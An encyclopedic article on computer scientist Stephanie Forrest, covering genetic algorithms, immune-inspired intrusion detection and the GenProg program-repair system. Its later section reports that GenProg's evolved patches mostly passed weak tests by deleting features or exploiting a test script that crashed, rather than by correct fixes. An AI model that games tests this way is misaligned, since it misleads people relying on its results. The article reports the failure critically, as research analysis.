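# Stephanie Forrest: her career from genetic algorithms to computer immunology and program repair

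## How did Stephanie Forrest come to genetic algorithms and to Los Alamos?

Stephanie Forrest is an American computer scientist who applies ideas from biology to computing and uses computers to study biology. She directs the Biodesign Center for Biocomputation, Security and Society at Arizona State University, which has named her a Regents Professor for 2026, its highest faculty honour, according to ASU News' *From wannabe high school math teacher to Regents Professor* (2026). She is best known for her work on computer defences modelled on the immune system and on software that repairs faulty programs by simulated evolution.

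Forrest first planned to teach high school mathematics. She took her B.A. in 1977 at St. John's College, which has no majors and bases its curriculum on the Great Books. Campbell reports in *Stephanie Forrest’s unique integration of computation, biology and health* (2024) that she studied mathematics from Euclid to Lobachevsky and science from Ptolemy to Einstein, including Darwin. She also had a year of biology, half spent reading original works on embryology and development and half on dissection and genetics experiments. Her senior thesis was on the incompleteness theorems that the logician Kurt Gödel formulated in 1931. They show that any consistent formal system that is strong enough for basic arithmetic, and whose axioms a machine could list, contains true statements it cannot prove. Stating this exactly requires a definition of what a machine can compute, so the subject leads quickly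 from logic to computer science. Forrest came to computer science this way, and she told Campbell that a love of tinkering with computers had nothing to do with it.

Forrest says she "stumbled into" the doctoral programme in Computer and Communication Sciences at the University of Michigan, where her professors included philosophers, linguists and cognitive scientists as well as engineers. One of them, John Holland, supervised her thesis, as the author note to *Adaptive Computation*, an article on his work by Forrest and Mitchell (2016), confirms. Holland had earned one of the world's first computer science doctorates in 1959. According to the University of Michigan's *John Henry Holland, Who Computerized Evolution, Dies at 86* (2015), he came across R. A. Fisher's *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* in the mathematics library and was astonished that ordinary calculus could start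 a revolution in genetics. He went on to look for a theory of adaptation general enough to cover economies and brains as well as species. Forrest recalls that both of them were out of step with what their colleagues called "core computer science", and that his encouragement let her stick to her own ideas. Her curriculum vitae (Forrest, 2022) dates her master's degree to 1982 and her doctorate to 1985.

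### Holland's algorithms and Forrest's thesis

Holland's best-known invention goes back to the 1960s. A genetic algorithm is a search method that keeps a population of candidate solutions, selects the better ones, and varies them by mutation and recombination. Somebody first has to write each candidate as a string, usually of 0s and 1s, and supply a fitness function, the score by which the search decides which candidates survive. Take strings of six bits and let fitness be the number of 1s. The best string is obviously 111111, which makes it easy to watch the method at work on a population of four:

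| Step | Strings | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Random start | 110100, 000111, 010000, 100000 | 2 |
| Selection | 110100, 000111, 110100, 000111 | 3 |
| Crossover | 110111, 000100, 100111, 010100 | 3 |
| Mutation | 110111, 000101, 100111, 010100 | 3.25 |

The starting strings have fitness 3, 3, 1 and 1. Selection is a random draw weighted by fitness, and here it took each of the better strings twice and the weaker ones not at all. Crossover then pairs the selected strings, cuts both strings in a pair at the same random point and swaps their tails. Cutting 110100 and 000111 after the third bit yields 110111, which has fitness 5, higher than either parent, and 000100, which has fitness 1. The second pair, cut after the first bit, yields strings with fitness 4 and 2. Mutation flips an occasional bit, here the last bit of 000100. The program then scores the new strings and repeats the process.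 Crossover spread out the scores without changing their average, so the next round of selection can favor a string with fitness 5.

Holland used patterns called schemas to explain why this should work. The schema 110\*\*\* stands for every six-bit string that begins with 110. Each six-bit string is an instance of 2^6 = 64 schemas, so scoring it gives a little evidence about all 64 at once, which Holland called implicit parallelism. His schema theorem shows that, under certain assumptions, schemas that stay above the average fitness receive an exponentially growing number of samples. The theorem does not explain where good new schemas come from, so researchers relied on the building-block hypothesis, which holds that crossover joins short, fit schemas into longer and fitter ones, as it joined 110 and 111 in the example.

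Forrest's doctoral work was on another of Holland's inventions, the classifier system, in which many if-then rules act in parallel. *Emergent Behaviors of Classifier Systems* (Forrest and Miller, 1989) describes it as three layers. At the bottom, rules read messages from a shared list and post new ones. For example, one rule might post "obstacle" when a robot's sensors detect a wall, and a second might turn the robot left whenever "obstacle" is on the list. The middle layer, which Holland called the bucket brigade, assigns credit. If turning left earns a reward, the second rule gains strength, and part of the gain passes back to the first rule, whose message triggered it. The top layer is the genetic algorithm, which treats each rule's strength as its fitness and breeds new rules from the strong ones.

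Forrest and Miller gave a practical reason for wanting programs in this form. In most programming languages one misplaced character can change what a program does completely, and they blamed this brittleness for the failure of earlier attempts to generate or debug programs by machine learning. In a classifier system almost any collection of rules makes a legal program, and the position of a rule does not matter. (Forrest's later experiments would make ordinary software look a good deal less fragile than this.)

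Her thesis used the parallelism of the classifier system to classify concepts in semantic networks written in KL-ONE. A semantic network stores knowledge as concepts joined by links such as "is a kind of", and KL-ONE was a family of languages for writing them. Classification here means finding where a concept belongs in the network, so "woman with children" goes below both "woman" and "parent". According to the abstract in a bibliography at Virginia Tech, Forrest first built general operations for controlling a classifier system, then restated KL-ONE in terms of those operations, and finally analysed the trade-offs between the number of processors, computation length and communication between processors. She ran the system as a software simulation, though the design looked suitable for hardware. She concluded that such machines could significantly cut the time that common semantic network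 operations take.

Forrest used the bottom layer of Holland's system as a parallel computer and programmed it herself. The abstract mentions neither the bucket brigade nor the genetic algorithm, and evolution seems to have become central to her research only after she left Michigan.

### Los Alamos and "emergent computation"

From 1985 to 1988 she worked in Palo Alto at Teknowledge, an expert-systems company, first as a scientist and then as a senior scientist. She told Campbell that she stayed in Silicon Valley long enough to discover that she cared much more about ideas than about making money. In 1988 she moved to New Mexico as a Director's Postdoctoral Fellow at the Center for Nonlinear Studies at Los Alamos National Laboratory. She has called the state possibly the only place in the world where her interests fitted together then. Los Alamos had people who thought about computation as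 a nonlinear dynamical system, the University of New Mexico had a computer science department that would take biology seriously, and the Santa Fe Institute, which Holland had helped to shape, was trying to found a science of complex systems.

In May 1989 she organised a conference at Los Alamos on what she called emergent computation. Her introduction to the proceedings defines the term in three parts, which her Los Alamos colleague Hiebeler copied out in *Emergent Computation (Steph's defs)* (1990). A collection of agents must each follow explicit instructions, their interactions must form global patterns that the instructions leave implicit, and there must be a natural way to interpret those patterns as computations. For example, a classifier system would qualify if a group of its rules evolved to jointly represent a concept that no single rule contains, such as "cooperation", and the system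 then used that concept in its reasoning.

The definition is loose because it depends heavily on what counts as a "natural" interpretation. Forrest wrote that emergent computation "cannot contribute magical computational properties". She recommended it as a way to design systems, hoping they would be more robust and efficient than existing ones. The proceedings appeared as an issue of the journal *Physica D* in 1990 and as a book from MIT Press in 1991. The 31 essays that Forrest collected in *Emergent Computation* cover topics including neural networks, classifier systems and biological networks. The contents list kept at the University of York includes W. Daniel Hillis's paper on improving simulated evolution by letting parasites evolve alongside the solutions.

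In her own contribution, Forrest and John Miller, of the Santa Fe Institute and Carnegie Mellon, wrote that classifier systems were poorly understood as wholes. Researchers had analysed the rules, the bucket brigade and the genetic algorithm separately, but the three were hard to get working together at all. Forrest and Miller knew of no learning classifier system that demonstrably handled high-level symbols except in highly artificial settings. They proposed to borrow from the theory of dynamical systems, particularly research on Boolean networks, where every node is on or off and its next state depends on the nodes that feed it. They could then study how many rules a system needs before anything interesting happens, when rules link up into chains, and how well the chains survive noise. They expected the borrowing to be awkward because the standard mathematics mostly describes continuous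 systems after they have settled down, whereas a classifier system moves in discrete steps and may never settle if its environment keeps changing.

### The royal road

In 1990 Forrest became an assistant professor at the University of New Mexico, and at about the same time she began working with the immunologist Alan Perelson. She also worked with Holland and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist whose doctorate Holland had co-supervised, to find out which problems genetic algorithms solve better than simpler methods, a question that the algorithms' success had left open. In *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms*, Mitchell, Forrest and Holland (1992) called the usual answer a "folk theorem". People believed that on a wide range of difficult problems, genetic algorithms would outdo hill climbing, which makes small changes to one candidate solution and keeps the improvements. They expected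 this because crossover combines partial solutions, but the belief had no firm theoretical grounds.

So the three of them built a problem on which it ought to be true. In the simplest version, R1, a candidate is a string of 64 bits divided into eight blocks of eight. A block of all 1s earns 8 points and any other block earns nothing, even if it has seven 1s, so a perfect string scores 64. A genetic algorithm should find finished blocks in different strings and combine them, following a "royal road" to the perfect string. A hill climber should do badly, because it would have to set many bits correctly before its score rose.

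In *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?* (1994), Mitchell, Holland and Forrest compared a genetic algorithm with three hill climbers over 200 runs. The genetic algorithm needed an average of 61,334 evaluations of the fitness function to find the perfect string. Two standard hill climbers never found it within the limit of 256,000 evaluations. But the third, random-mutation hill climbing, needed only 6,179, about a tenth as many as the genetic algorithm. This simple method flips one randomly chosen bit, keeps the new string if its score is equal or higher, and repeats.

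Random-mutation hill climbing succeeded where the other two hill climbers failed because it accepts changes that leave the score equal. On R1, most single flips have no effect on the score. The two standard methods accept only improvements, so they stall and start again from a new random string. Random-mutation hill climbing keeps changing the same string at random until a block happens to fill.

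Its speed is also easy to predict. Filling one block takes 301.2 evaluations on average. After that, one flip in eight lands inside the finished block and is wasted, so the second block takes 8/7 times as long as the first, the third 8/6 times as long, and the last eight times as long. The total is 301.2 × 8 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/8), or about 6,549 evaluations, reasonably close to the observed figure.

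The genetic algorithm's problem was what the three researchers called hitchhiking. Once a string completes a block, selection rapidly copies the string, including any 0s elsewhere in it. Soon most of the population shares those 0s, so the strings no longer act as the independent samples that implicit parallelism depends on. Blocks close to the completed one are affected most, because crossover seldom separates neighbouring blocks.

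To see what a genetic algorithm could do without this handicap, they analysed an idealised one. It draws a new random string each time and copies any missing block it finds into a saved string. For N blocks of K bits, it needs roughly 2^K × (log N + 0.58) evaluations, or about 700 on R1. This is faster than random-mutation hill climbing by a factor of about N. The algorithm is impractical because it requires knowing the blocks in advance, but it sets a lower bound on the number of evaluations and indicates that a real genetic algorithm should have a large population, slow selection and enough mutation to keep any single bit from becoming fixed.

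They tried this on a new function, R4, with 128 bits and sixteen blocks. A string's score rises only slightly as it assembles blocks into pairs and then into groups of four, so that no early success can take over the population. The genetic algorithm formed pairs and fours much faster than the hill climber did, and reached the fours about twice as often. This is only modest support for the genetic algorithm, because they had designed R4 after learning what hurt its performance, they reported only 37 runs, and neither method assembled even a group of eight within a million evaluations.

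The negative result has held up better. Mitchell and Forrest concluded in *Fitness Landscapes* (1997) that the building-block hypothesis is not enough to predict where a genetic algorithm will do well, and Belding still called the hypothesis controversial in *Potholes on the Royal Road* (2001). But Prügel-Bennett, in *When A Genetic Algorithm Outperforms Hill-Climbing* (2004), constructed another toy problem, a slope interrupted by hurdles, on which a genetic algorithm with crossover substantially outperformed the hill climbers.

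### Holland's legacy

Holland died in August 2015. In an article published a year later, Forrest and Mitchell described genetic algorithms as only one offshoot of his larger project, a theory of systems that go on adapting, and wrote that the algorithms' commercial success was to him "just icing on the cake". Economists and biologists of his day mostly looked for stable equilibria, but Holland thought that a system in stable equilibrium was essentially dead. He valued models that show how a mechanism could produce a kind of behaviour, even if they make no detailed predictions. Forrest had worked on one such model, Echo, a simulated ecology in which agents evolve tags, trade, and sometimes deceive each other by mimicry.

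The two former students wrote that the most controversial point in his theory was how far anyone can show, by experiment or mathematics, that adaptive systems really follow the principles he proposed. Their own royal road results are part of the reason for doubt. They also wrote that the bucket brigade, used in classifier systems, anticipated ideas in modern reinforcement learning, but that other methods had become more popular for practical control problems.

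They also credited Holland with teaching generations of Michigan students to look for computation in nature, an idea they said remained somewhat controversial despite its successes. They listed the use of mechanisms from immunology to improve computer security among those successes. Forrest had already connected that work to her teacher in 1999, when she and Steven Hofmeyr presented a paper at a celebration in his honour at Michigan. She lists it in *EAL Publications* as "John Holland's invisible hand: An artificial immune system".

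## How did she use the immune system as a model for computer security?

Forrest's work with the immunologist Alan Perelson went in two directions. Computational immunology uses computer models to study real immune systems, while computer immunology designs computer defences on principles taken from the immune system. Most of what the two have done together is about real immune systems, especially how they remember past infections, according to Somayaji, in *Learning from the Immune System*. (Anil Somayaji took his doctorate with Forrest and co-wrote much of her security research.)

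Many modellers describe immune responses with differential equations. Forrest and Perelson instead represented the molecules as strings of 0s and 1s, with a closer match between two strings representing stronger recognition. This drastically simplifies the chemistry, but files and programs are already strings of 0s and 1s, so the model could be applied to a computer almost unchanged.

### Negative selection

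The body makes the receptors on its T cells, a kind of white blood cell, by a partly random genetic process, so some receptors inevitably fit the body's own proteins. Young T cells mature in the thymus, an organ behind the breastbone, where those that bind to the body's own proteins die. The survivors can recognise foreign proteins that the body has never encountered.

In *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer*, Forrest, Perelson and colleagues (1994) turned this process into a way of detecting changes to files, which researchers now call negative selection. Most virus detectors of the time searched for patterns from known viruses, so they could miss new ones. Negative selection needs only a clean copy of the data. The program cuts the data into strings of equal length and generates random strings. It discards ("censors") every random string that matches a data string and keeps the rest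 as detectors. If a detector later matches something in the data, either the data or the detector has changed.

Two strings match if they agree in at least r neighbouring positions. Suppose that r is 2 and the data consist of 1011, 0111, 0011 and 0000. Three random candidates fare as follows:

| Candidate | Longest run shared with a data string | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 3 (with 0000) | Rejected |
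| 1100 | 2 (with 0000) | Rejected |
| 1101 | 1 | Kept |

If a virus changes 0000 to 0100, the detector 1101 agrees with the new string in the second and third positions, and the program reports a change. If the virus changes 0011 to 0010, the detector agrees with the new string in no position, so the program misses the change. Trying more candidates would not help, because 1101 is the only one of the sixteen possible strings that survives censoring. Researchers call an undetectable string like 0010 a hole.

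With longer strings the method has more room. Forrest and colleagues gave an approximate formula for the chance that two random strings match:

P ≈ m^−r × [(l − r)(m − 1)/m + 1]

Here l is the length of the strings and m is the number of symbols in the alphabet. For strings of 32 bits and r = 8, this comes to 2^−8 × (24 × ½ + 1) = 13/256, or about 0.051, close to the exact value of 0.0502. One detector will therefore miss a random new string about 95% of the time, but N detectors will all miss it with probability (1 − 0.0502)^N. Keeping that probability to 10% takes about −ln(0.1)/0.0502 = 45.9 detectors. Forrest and colleagues rounded up to 46, for a predicted miss rate of 9.4%.

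A set of 46 detectors should be enough for any amount of data, but finding them gets harder as the data grows, because each extra data string gives a candidate another chance of being rejected. Protecting 8 random strings took 69 candidates on average, while protecting 128 strings, or 512 bytes, took 34,915. The detectors in the 128-string test also missed 15.7% of changes. By the same formula, protecting four kilobytes would require more than 10^24 candidates, but only about 4.3 billion different 32-bit strings exist.

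Real programs were much easier to protect, presumably because they are far from random. The formula predicts that generating ten detectors for a DOS program of 655 strings, with r = 9, would require roughly 100 million candidates. Forrest and colleagues needed 7,274, and the ten detectors caught an infection by the Timid virus in essentially every trial. This was an easy test because the virus adds 300 bytes, which alters dozens of strings at once. In 1996 Forrest, Patrik D'haeseleer and Paul Helman published faster ways of generating detectors, whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the data.

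Forrest and colleagues also saw an advantage in the amount of computation needed to generate detectors, because anyone who altered a file would have to generate a new set to hide the change. Each computer could also have its own random set, so a change missed on one machine might be detected on another. In one experiment, 50 detectors missed a single-character change in a compiled program 62% of the time. Five machines with independent detectors would all miss it 0.62^5, or about 9%, of the time.

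The method still required data that were clean at the start and seldom changed afterwards. That is a reasonable assumption for installed program files, but much of a computer's activity changes constantly.

### A sense of self for Unix

Forrest wrote *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996) with her doctoral students Steven Hofmeyr and Somayaji, and Thomas Longstaff of the CERT Coordination Center, a computer security group at Carnegie Mellon University. They looked for something that stays the same while a computer is in use. They credited the idea of a computer immune system to Forrest's collaboration with Perelson.

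Forrest's team chose to monitor system calls, the requests that a running program makes to the operating system, such as to open or read a file. A program can do little damage without them. The team monitored only programs that run with special privileges, which are the most dangerous to lose control of and tend to repeat the same few jobs. They recorded only the order of the calls and ignored details such as which file the program opened.

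Their paper works through a short example. Suppose that a program normally makes these eight calls: open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close. (The call mmap maps a file or other data into memory, and getrlimit asks how much of a resource the program may use.) The monitor records which calls come one, two and three places after each call:

| Call | Next | Second after | Third after |
|---|---|---|---|
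| open | read, getrlimit | mmap | mmap, close |
| read | mmap | mmap | open |
| mmap | mmap, open, close | open, getrlimit | getrlimit, mmap |
| getrlimit | mmap | close | |

Suppose the fourth call in a later run is open instead of mmap. The run then contains four pairs that are not in the table: open followed by open three places later, read followed by open two places later, open followed directly by open, and open followed by getrlimit two places later. A trace of eight calls contains 18 such pairs, so the mismatch rate is 4/18, or 22%.

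Most of the experiments were on sendmail, a widely used Unix mail program. The team wrote 112 test messages to exercise as many of its features as possible. These produced more than 1.5 million system calls, but with a window of six calls the table needed only about 1,500 entries. Other programs looked quite different from sendmail, with mismatch rates of roughly 5% to 32% against its table. The team then tried several attacks, two break-ins that failed because the system had been patched, and one innocent fault:

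| Event | Program | Mismatch rate, window of six |
|---|---|---|
| sunsendmailcp, which gives a local user full control | sendmail | 4.1% |
| syslog buffer overflow, four runs | sendmail | 1.5% to 4.2% |
| decode, which lets an outsider alter some files | sendmail | 0.3% |
| lprcp, which overwrites a file through the print queue | lpr | 1.4% |
| Two failed break-ins | sendmail | 0.4% and 1.7% |
| Mail forwarded in an endless loop by mistake | sendmail | 1.8% |

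Every attack produced mismatches. Normal sendmail had a mismatch rate of zero because the team had kept adding mismatches from normal messages to the table until none were left, so the experiment could not measure false alarms. The mail loop had a higher mismatch rate than two of the four kinds of attack, so the rate alone cannot distinguish an intruder from a fault. The team set no threshold for raising an alarm and called the results preliminary. They expected to miss some attacks, such as an intruder logging in with somebody else's password, because this need not make any program behave unusually.

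The paper nevertheless became one of Forrest's best known. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, where she had presented it, gave it a Test of Time Award in 2020.

### False alarms

The next step was to try the method on computers that people were using. In *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (1998), Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji traced programs in live use as well as in scripted tests. A year later, in *Detecting Intrusions Using System Calls*, Warrender, Forrest and Pearlmutter asked whether a more sophisticated model of the data would do better. They had far more data, including 44.5 million system calls from sendmail on a working mail server.

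They compared four methods. The simplest stores every sequence of six calls that occurs in normal use and raises an alarm when enough of the last 20 sequences are missing from the store. A variant also treats rare sequences as suspicious. The third method uses RIPPER, a program that learns rules for predicting the next call. The fourth uses hidden Markov models, which represent a program as moving between unobservable states, each with its own probabilities of producing each call.

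Hidden Markov models were the most accurate on average, but training one on the largest data set took about two months, while each of the other methods took a few hours. The simplest method was nearly as accurate, and at suitable thresholds both detected an average of 96.9% of the intrusions. The variant that penalised rare sequences consistently gave more false alarms than the others.

The false alarm rate varied by orders of magnitude between programs and depended much more on the program than on the method. A single run often contains about a thousand calls, so even one false alarm per thousand sequences would flag roughly every run. Warrender and colleagues concluded that choosing what to monitor matters more than choosing how to analyse it. They studied only a handful of programs and did not test for statistical significance, but their result is a good reason to check that extra complexity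 improves a detector before adding it.

Somayaji dealt with false alarms by making them less harmful. His extension to the Linux operating system, called pH for "process homeostasis", slows a suspicious program down instead of stopping it. Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji (2008) explain in *The Evolution of System-call Monitoring* that an isolated unusual call causes a delay too short to notice, while a cluster of them causes exponentially longer delays. Real attacks tended to cause delays of hours or days, long enough for most network connections to time out. A false alarm usually caused the user very little trouble, and when it caused more, the user could override the delay manually.

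This answer is attractive because the detector no longer has to be right every time, but it did not become the standard one. Sana Security sold a product, Primary Response, that monitored system calls and blocked suspicious ones that manipulated files. Attackers can try to imitate a program's normal behaviour. Forrest and colleagues replied that normal behaviour differs between installations, but they accepted that system-call monitoring should not be the only defence.

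### Networks and diversity

Hofmeyr's doctoral thesis, finished in 1999, extended negative selection from single computers to a network. Hofmeyr and Forrest's *Architecture for an Artificial Immune System* describes a general design called ARTIS and a version for monitoring network traffic called LISYS. Detectors are spread over many locations, with no central control. Each starts as a random string, and the system deletes it if it matches any string it encounters during a trial period. A surviving detector must match several times within a short period to signal an anomaly, because its count of matches decays. This reduces false alarms from isolated oddities. Activated detectors can also leave behind a memory that helps the system respond faster to the same kind of intrusion later. Hofmeyr and Forrest reported that LISYS detected intrusions with few false alarms. However, if an attack is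 common during the trial period, the system will delete the detectors that could have caught it.

Forrest also drew on the immune system for a defence that doesn't rely on detecting attacks. People's immune systems differ, so a disease that kills one person may spare another, but an attack that works on one computer will usually work on all others with the same software. In *Building Diverse Computer Systems*, Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley (1997) proposed making computers differ at random in ways that users would not notice. They altered a compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, so that it added between 8 and 64 bytes of unused space to larger blocks of a program's working memory. This moved the data that a buffer overflow attack needs to overwrite. The change stopped an attack on the printing program lpr. It had a negligible effect on the running time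 of two other programs and increased use of that memory by an estimated 10% to 15%. One blocked attack is weak evidence, and they noted that other parts of memory remained predictable. Forrest later extended the idea with Barrantes, Ackley and colleagues (2003) in *Randomized instruction set emulation to disrupt binary code injection attacks*. They gave each program its own private set of machine instructions, so that foreign code would not run properly.

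Diversity has probably been the most successful of these ideas. Mainstream operating systems now randomise where programs keep things in memory, and by 2008 Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji described diversity as widely adopted. But they wrote that some of their other principles, such as gradual responses and defences that adapt to change, remained controversial, and that most researchers had ignored the case for general-purpose mechanisms and for systems that run without human supervision. They also knew of no paper proposing a simpler way to monitor system calls than their own.

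Somayaji's more recent assessment, written for a Santa Fe Institute collection of foundational papers, is similarly mixed. He considers the 1994 paper foundational partly because of the research it inspired and partly because it shows how much remains to be done where computer science meets immunology. He is hardly neutral, but he does not present the problem as solved. Forrest has not given up on the analogy. *CyberBio*, her list of publications on the subject, includes a 2023 paper she wrote with Perelson and 20 others on lessons from biological defences for cybersecurity.

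### Models of real disease

Forrest continued to work on computational immunology alongside security. Studies of influenza had produced conflicting results on whether people vaccinated every year are less protected than people vaccinated for the first time. In 1999 her former doctoral student Derek Smith proposed an explanation with her, Ackley and Perelson. They suggested that protection depends on how closely the successive vaccines resemble each other and the strain in circulation, since antibodies left over from last year can clear away a similar vaccine before it provokes a new response. They tested this with a computer model of the immune response on seven past outbreaks, and its predictions for repeat vaccination correlated well with the observed results (0.87). During the COVID-19 pandemic Forrest worked on a much larger model, SIMCoV, with Melanie Moses, a former postdoctoral researcher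 of hers at the University of New Mexico. Published in 2021, it simulates the spread of SARS-CoV-2 through hundreds of millions of lung cells and the arrival of T cells to fight it. In the simulations, infections that started at many scattered sites produced more virus than those that started at a few, which may help to explain why the amount of virus varies so much between patients.

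## How did she and her colleagues repair programs by evolution, and how well did it work?

Forrest's work on program repair began with a conversation in a lunch line. She told ASU News that she was at a meeting of a large research project when she met a young University of Virginia professor who worked on software engineering. She considered software engineering "the world's most boring topic", but the meeting was even more boring, so she asked to hear more. The professor was almost certainly Westley Weimer, since Forrest's curriculum vitae lists them both on a project about self-regenerating computer systems that the US Air Force funded from 2007 to 2012. ASU News dates the conversation to 2009, but it probably took place in 2007 or 2008, because their first joint paper came out in May 2009.

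Weimer already had an algorithm for repairing programs, but it needed a formal specification, a precise statement of what the program may and may not do. Few programs have a specification, but many have tests, each of which runs the program on some input and checks the result. *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming* (2009) presented a method that needs only a program's source code and its tests. Weimer and Forrest developed the method, which the team later named GenProg, with ThanhVu Nguyen, Forrest's doctoral student, and Claire Le Goues, then at Virginia.

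### How GenProg works

GenProg is a genetic algorithm whose candidates are programs, a technique called genetic programming. Suppose a program should print the average of a list of marks, or "no marks" if the list is empty. It passes the first of its two tests, printing 6 when given the marks 4 and 8. The second test gives it an empty list. It should print "no marks" and stop, but it carries on to line 4, divides by zero and crashes.

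| Line | Statement | Passing test visits it | Failing test visits it | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add up the marks | Yes | Yes | 0.01 |
| 2 | If the list is empty, do line 3 | Yes | Yes | 0.01 |
| 3 | Print "no marks" | No | Yes | 1 |
| 4 | Print the total divided by the number of marks | Yes | Yes | 0.01 |
| 5 | Stop | Yes | No | 0 |

GenProg begins by recording which statements each test runs. A statement that only the failing test runs is the most likely place for a repair and gets a weight of 1. Statements that both tests run get a small weight, and GenProg does not change the rest. It then makes a population of 40 variants by random mutation. In the better of the two settings the team tried, a mutation hits line 3 about 6% of the time and line 4 only 0.06% of the time.

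A mutation deletes the statement, inserts a copy of another statement after it, or swaps it with another statement. The other statement can come from anywhere in the program, but GenProg never writes a new one. Weimer and colleagues expected that a program with a mistake in one place would often do the same thing correctly somewhere else. Here the missing piece is "stop", which is already on line 5.

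GenProg compiles each variant and runs the tests. A variant earns 1 point for passing each test that the original program passed and 10 points for passing each test that the original failed. The original program scores 1. Deleting line 4 scores 10, because the program now handles an empty list but no longer prints any averages. Inserting a copy of "stop" after line 3 scores 11, the maximum. A variant that does not compile scores 0. If no variant reaches the maximum, GenProg selects the better ones, crosses them with the original program, mutates the results and tries again, for up to ten generations.

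The successful variant often also contains useless changes, such as a second copy of line 1 placed after the new "stop", where it can never run. To produce the final patch, GenProg discards changes until removing any one of the rest would make a test fail.

The tests are GenProg's only information about what the program should do. Without the test that uses the marks 4 and 8, GenProg would accept deleting line 4 as a complete repair.

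### From ten bugs to 105

The team tried the method on ten C programs with a total of 63,000 lines. The bugs included infinite loops, crashes and security holes. Each program had one failing test and two to six passing ones. GenProg repaired all ten in at least some of 100 trials, but the success rate ranged from 5% to 100%, with an average of 59%. A successful trial took about three minutes, and the trimmed patches averaged four lines. Without the weights that narrowed the search, GenProg never repaired even a 22-line example.

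Some of the patches removed more than the bug. GenProg fixed an infinite loop in indent, a program that formats source code, by removing its handling of one style of comment. It closed a security hole in a version of Tetris by no longer reading the user's preferences. For a web server, the team ran the experiment with and without a test of POST requests, which browsers use to send data. GenProg fixed the security hole and kept the feature when the test was included, but disabled POST requests altogether when it wasn't. Weimer and colleagues reported these losses and suggested that a fast repair that removes a minor feature may sometimes be worth having.

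Their work won a gold medal in 2009 at the Humies, a competition for results of evolutionary computing that rival human work. Forrest's list of *Publications on Software Engineering* also records 2019 awards for their paper and a companion from the same year, *A Genetic Programming Approach to Automated Software Repair* by Forrest, Nguyen and colleagues. The International Conference on Software Engineering named the first its most influential paper of 2009, and the evolutionary computing group of the Association for Computing Machinery gave the second its impact award.

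Ten hand-picked bugs can't reliably show how often a method will work in practice. For *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (2012), Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues searched the histories of eight open-source programs for revisions that made a failing test pass. They found 105 defects that programmers had thought worth fixing, in programs totaling 5.1 million lines of code with 10,193 tests.

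They had to rebuild GenProg to handle programs of this size. They stored each candidate as a list of edits instead of a complete copy of the program, because a population of complete copies would not fit in memory for at least 36 of the defects. GenProg now inserted only statements whose variables existed at the new location, which cut the share of candidates that failed to compile from 32% to under 10%. It also scored most candidates on a random tenth of the passing tests and ran the full set only on those that did best.

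GenProg produced patches that passed its tests for 55 of the 105 defects. Renting the computers cost $403 in total, or $7.32 per repair counting the failed searches, and a successful search took 96 minutes on average. A lead engineer of Mozilla's browser software told Le Goues and colleagues that this would be "incredibly cheap" if it carried over to Mozilla, but cautioned that a fix has to be the right one. The researchers compared only two patches in detail with human-written fixes, and left a proper study of patch quality for later.

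### Were the patches right?

Four researchers at MIT did that study, *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015). They took the 414 patches behind the 55 repairs, ran the patched programs on the original test inputs and checked the output. Only 110 patches, for 18 defects, gave the right output even on those inputs, and only five, for two defects, were correct.

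| Program | Lines of code | Tests | Defects | Repaired, according to the 2012 study | Right output on the test inputs | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fbc | 97,000 | 773 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| gmp | 145,000 | 146 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| gzip | 491,000 | 12 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| libtiff | 77,000 | 78 | 24 | 17 | 3 | 0 |
| lighttpd | 62,000 | 295 | 9 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| php | 1,046,000 | 8,471 | 44 | 28 | 5 | 1 |
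| python | 407,000 | 355 | 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| wireshark | 2,814,000 | 63 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 5,139,000 | 10,193 | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |

The whole drop from 55 to 18 comes from two programs, libtiff and PHP. For libtiff, which processes images, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program exited without reporting an error. The developers of PHP, a programming language for websites, had written their test script in PHP, and GenProg ran that script on the patched version. If a patch broke PHP so badly that the script crashed, GenProg would record a success.

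Forrest co-wrote *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of first-hand accounts of evolving programs that subverted their makers' intentions or exposed unnoticed bugs in their code. The PHP patches are much the same. Selection favours whatever scores well, and a flaw in the scoring is often easier to find than a solution.

The drop from 18 to two is more worrying, because better test scripts would not have prevented it. Qi and colleagues found that 104 of the 110 patches amounted to a single deletion or an early exit. In a typical case, one test exposed a bug in a feature that no other test used, and GenProg removed the feature. One patch for libtiff deleted a faulty safety check, which reopened a hole that an attacker could use to run code remotely. Deletion is occasionally right, as when GenProg's one repair to Python removed 17 lines of date handling that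 the human programmers had also removed. But Qi and colleagues wrote a much simpler program, Kali, that can only remove functionality, and it produced correct patches for three of the 105 defects. With two correct repairs for $403, GenProg cost about $200 per correct repair.

They also doubted that evolution was contributing much. Most of the defects had only one failing test, so a candidate that came close to passing it scored no better than one that did not. RSRepair, a rival system that searches at random, reportedly found patches in fewer trials than GenProg. Forrest had met a similar difficulty in the royal road experiments, where an incomplete block of bits added nothing to the score.

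GenProg's developers accepted part of the criticism. Later in 2015, Le Goues, Holtschulte and colleagues expanded the collection to 185 defects and checked it more rigorously, as they describe in *The ManyBugs and IntroClass Benchmarks for Automated Repair of C Programs*. On the benchmarks' web page they thank Qi and colleagues, call libtiff's tests "particularly weak" and explain that they had relied on each program's developers for its tests. In 2017 Forrest, Weimer, Le Goues and Yuriy Brun published a note with results from other test scripts.

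In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), the four inventors of GenProg consider it too strict to judge a patch by comparing it with a human programmer's, as researchers now usually do, because there are endless ways to fix a bug. One GenProg patch, for example, limited a directory server to 127 kinds of request tag, which nobody would notice because the server defines only 30. They also recalled an experiment in which GenProg closed a hole in a web server's copy of PHP by disabling one kind of text replacement. When they replayed 12,000 past PHP requests, the share with altered answers was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

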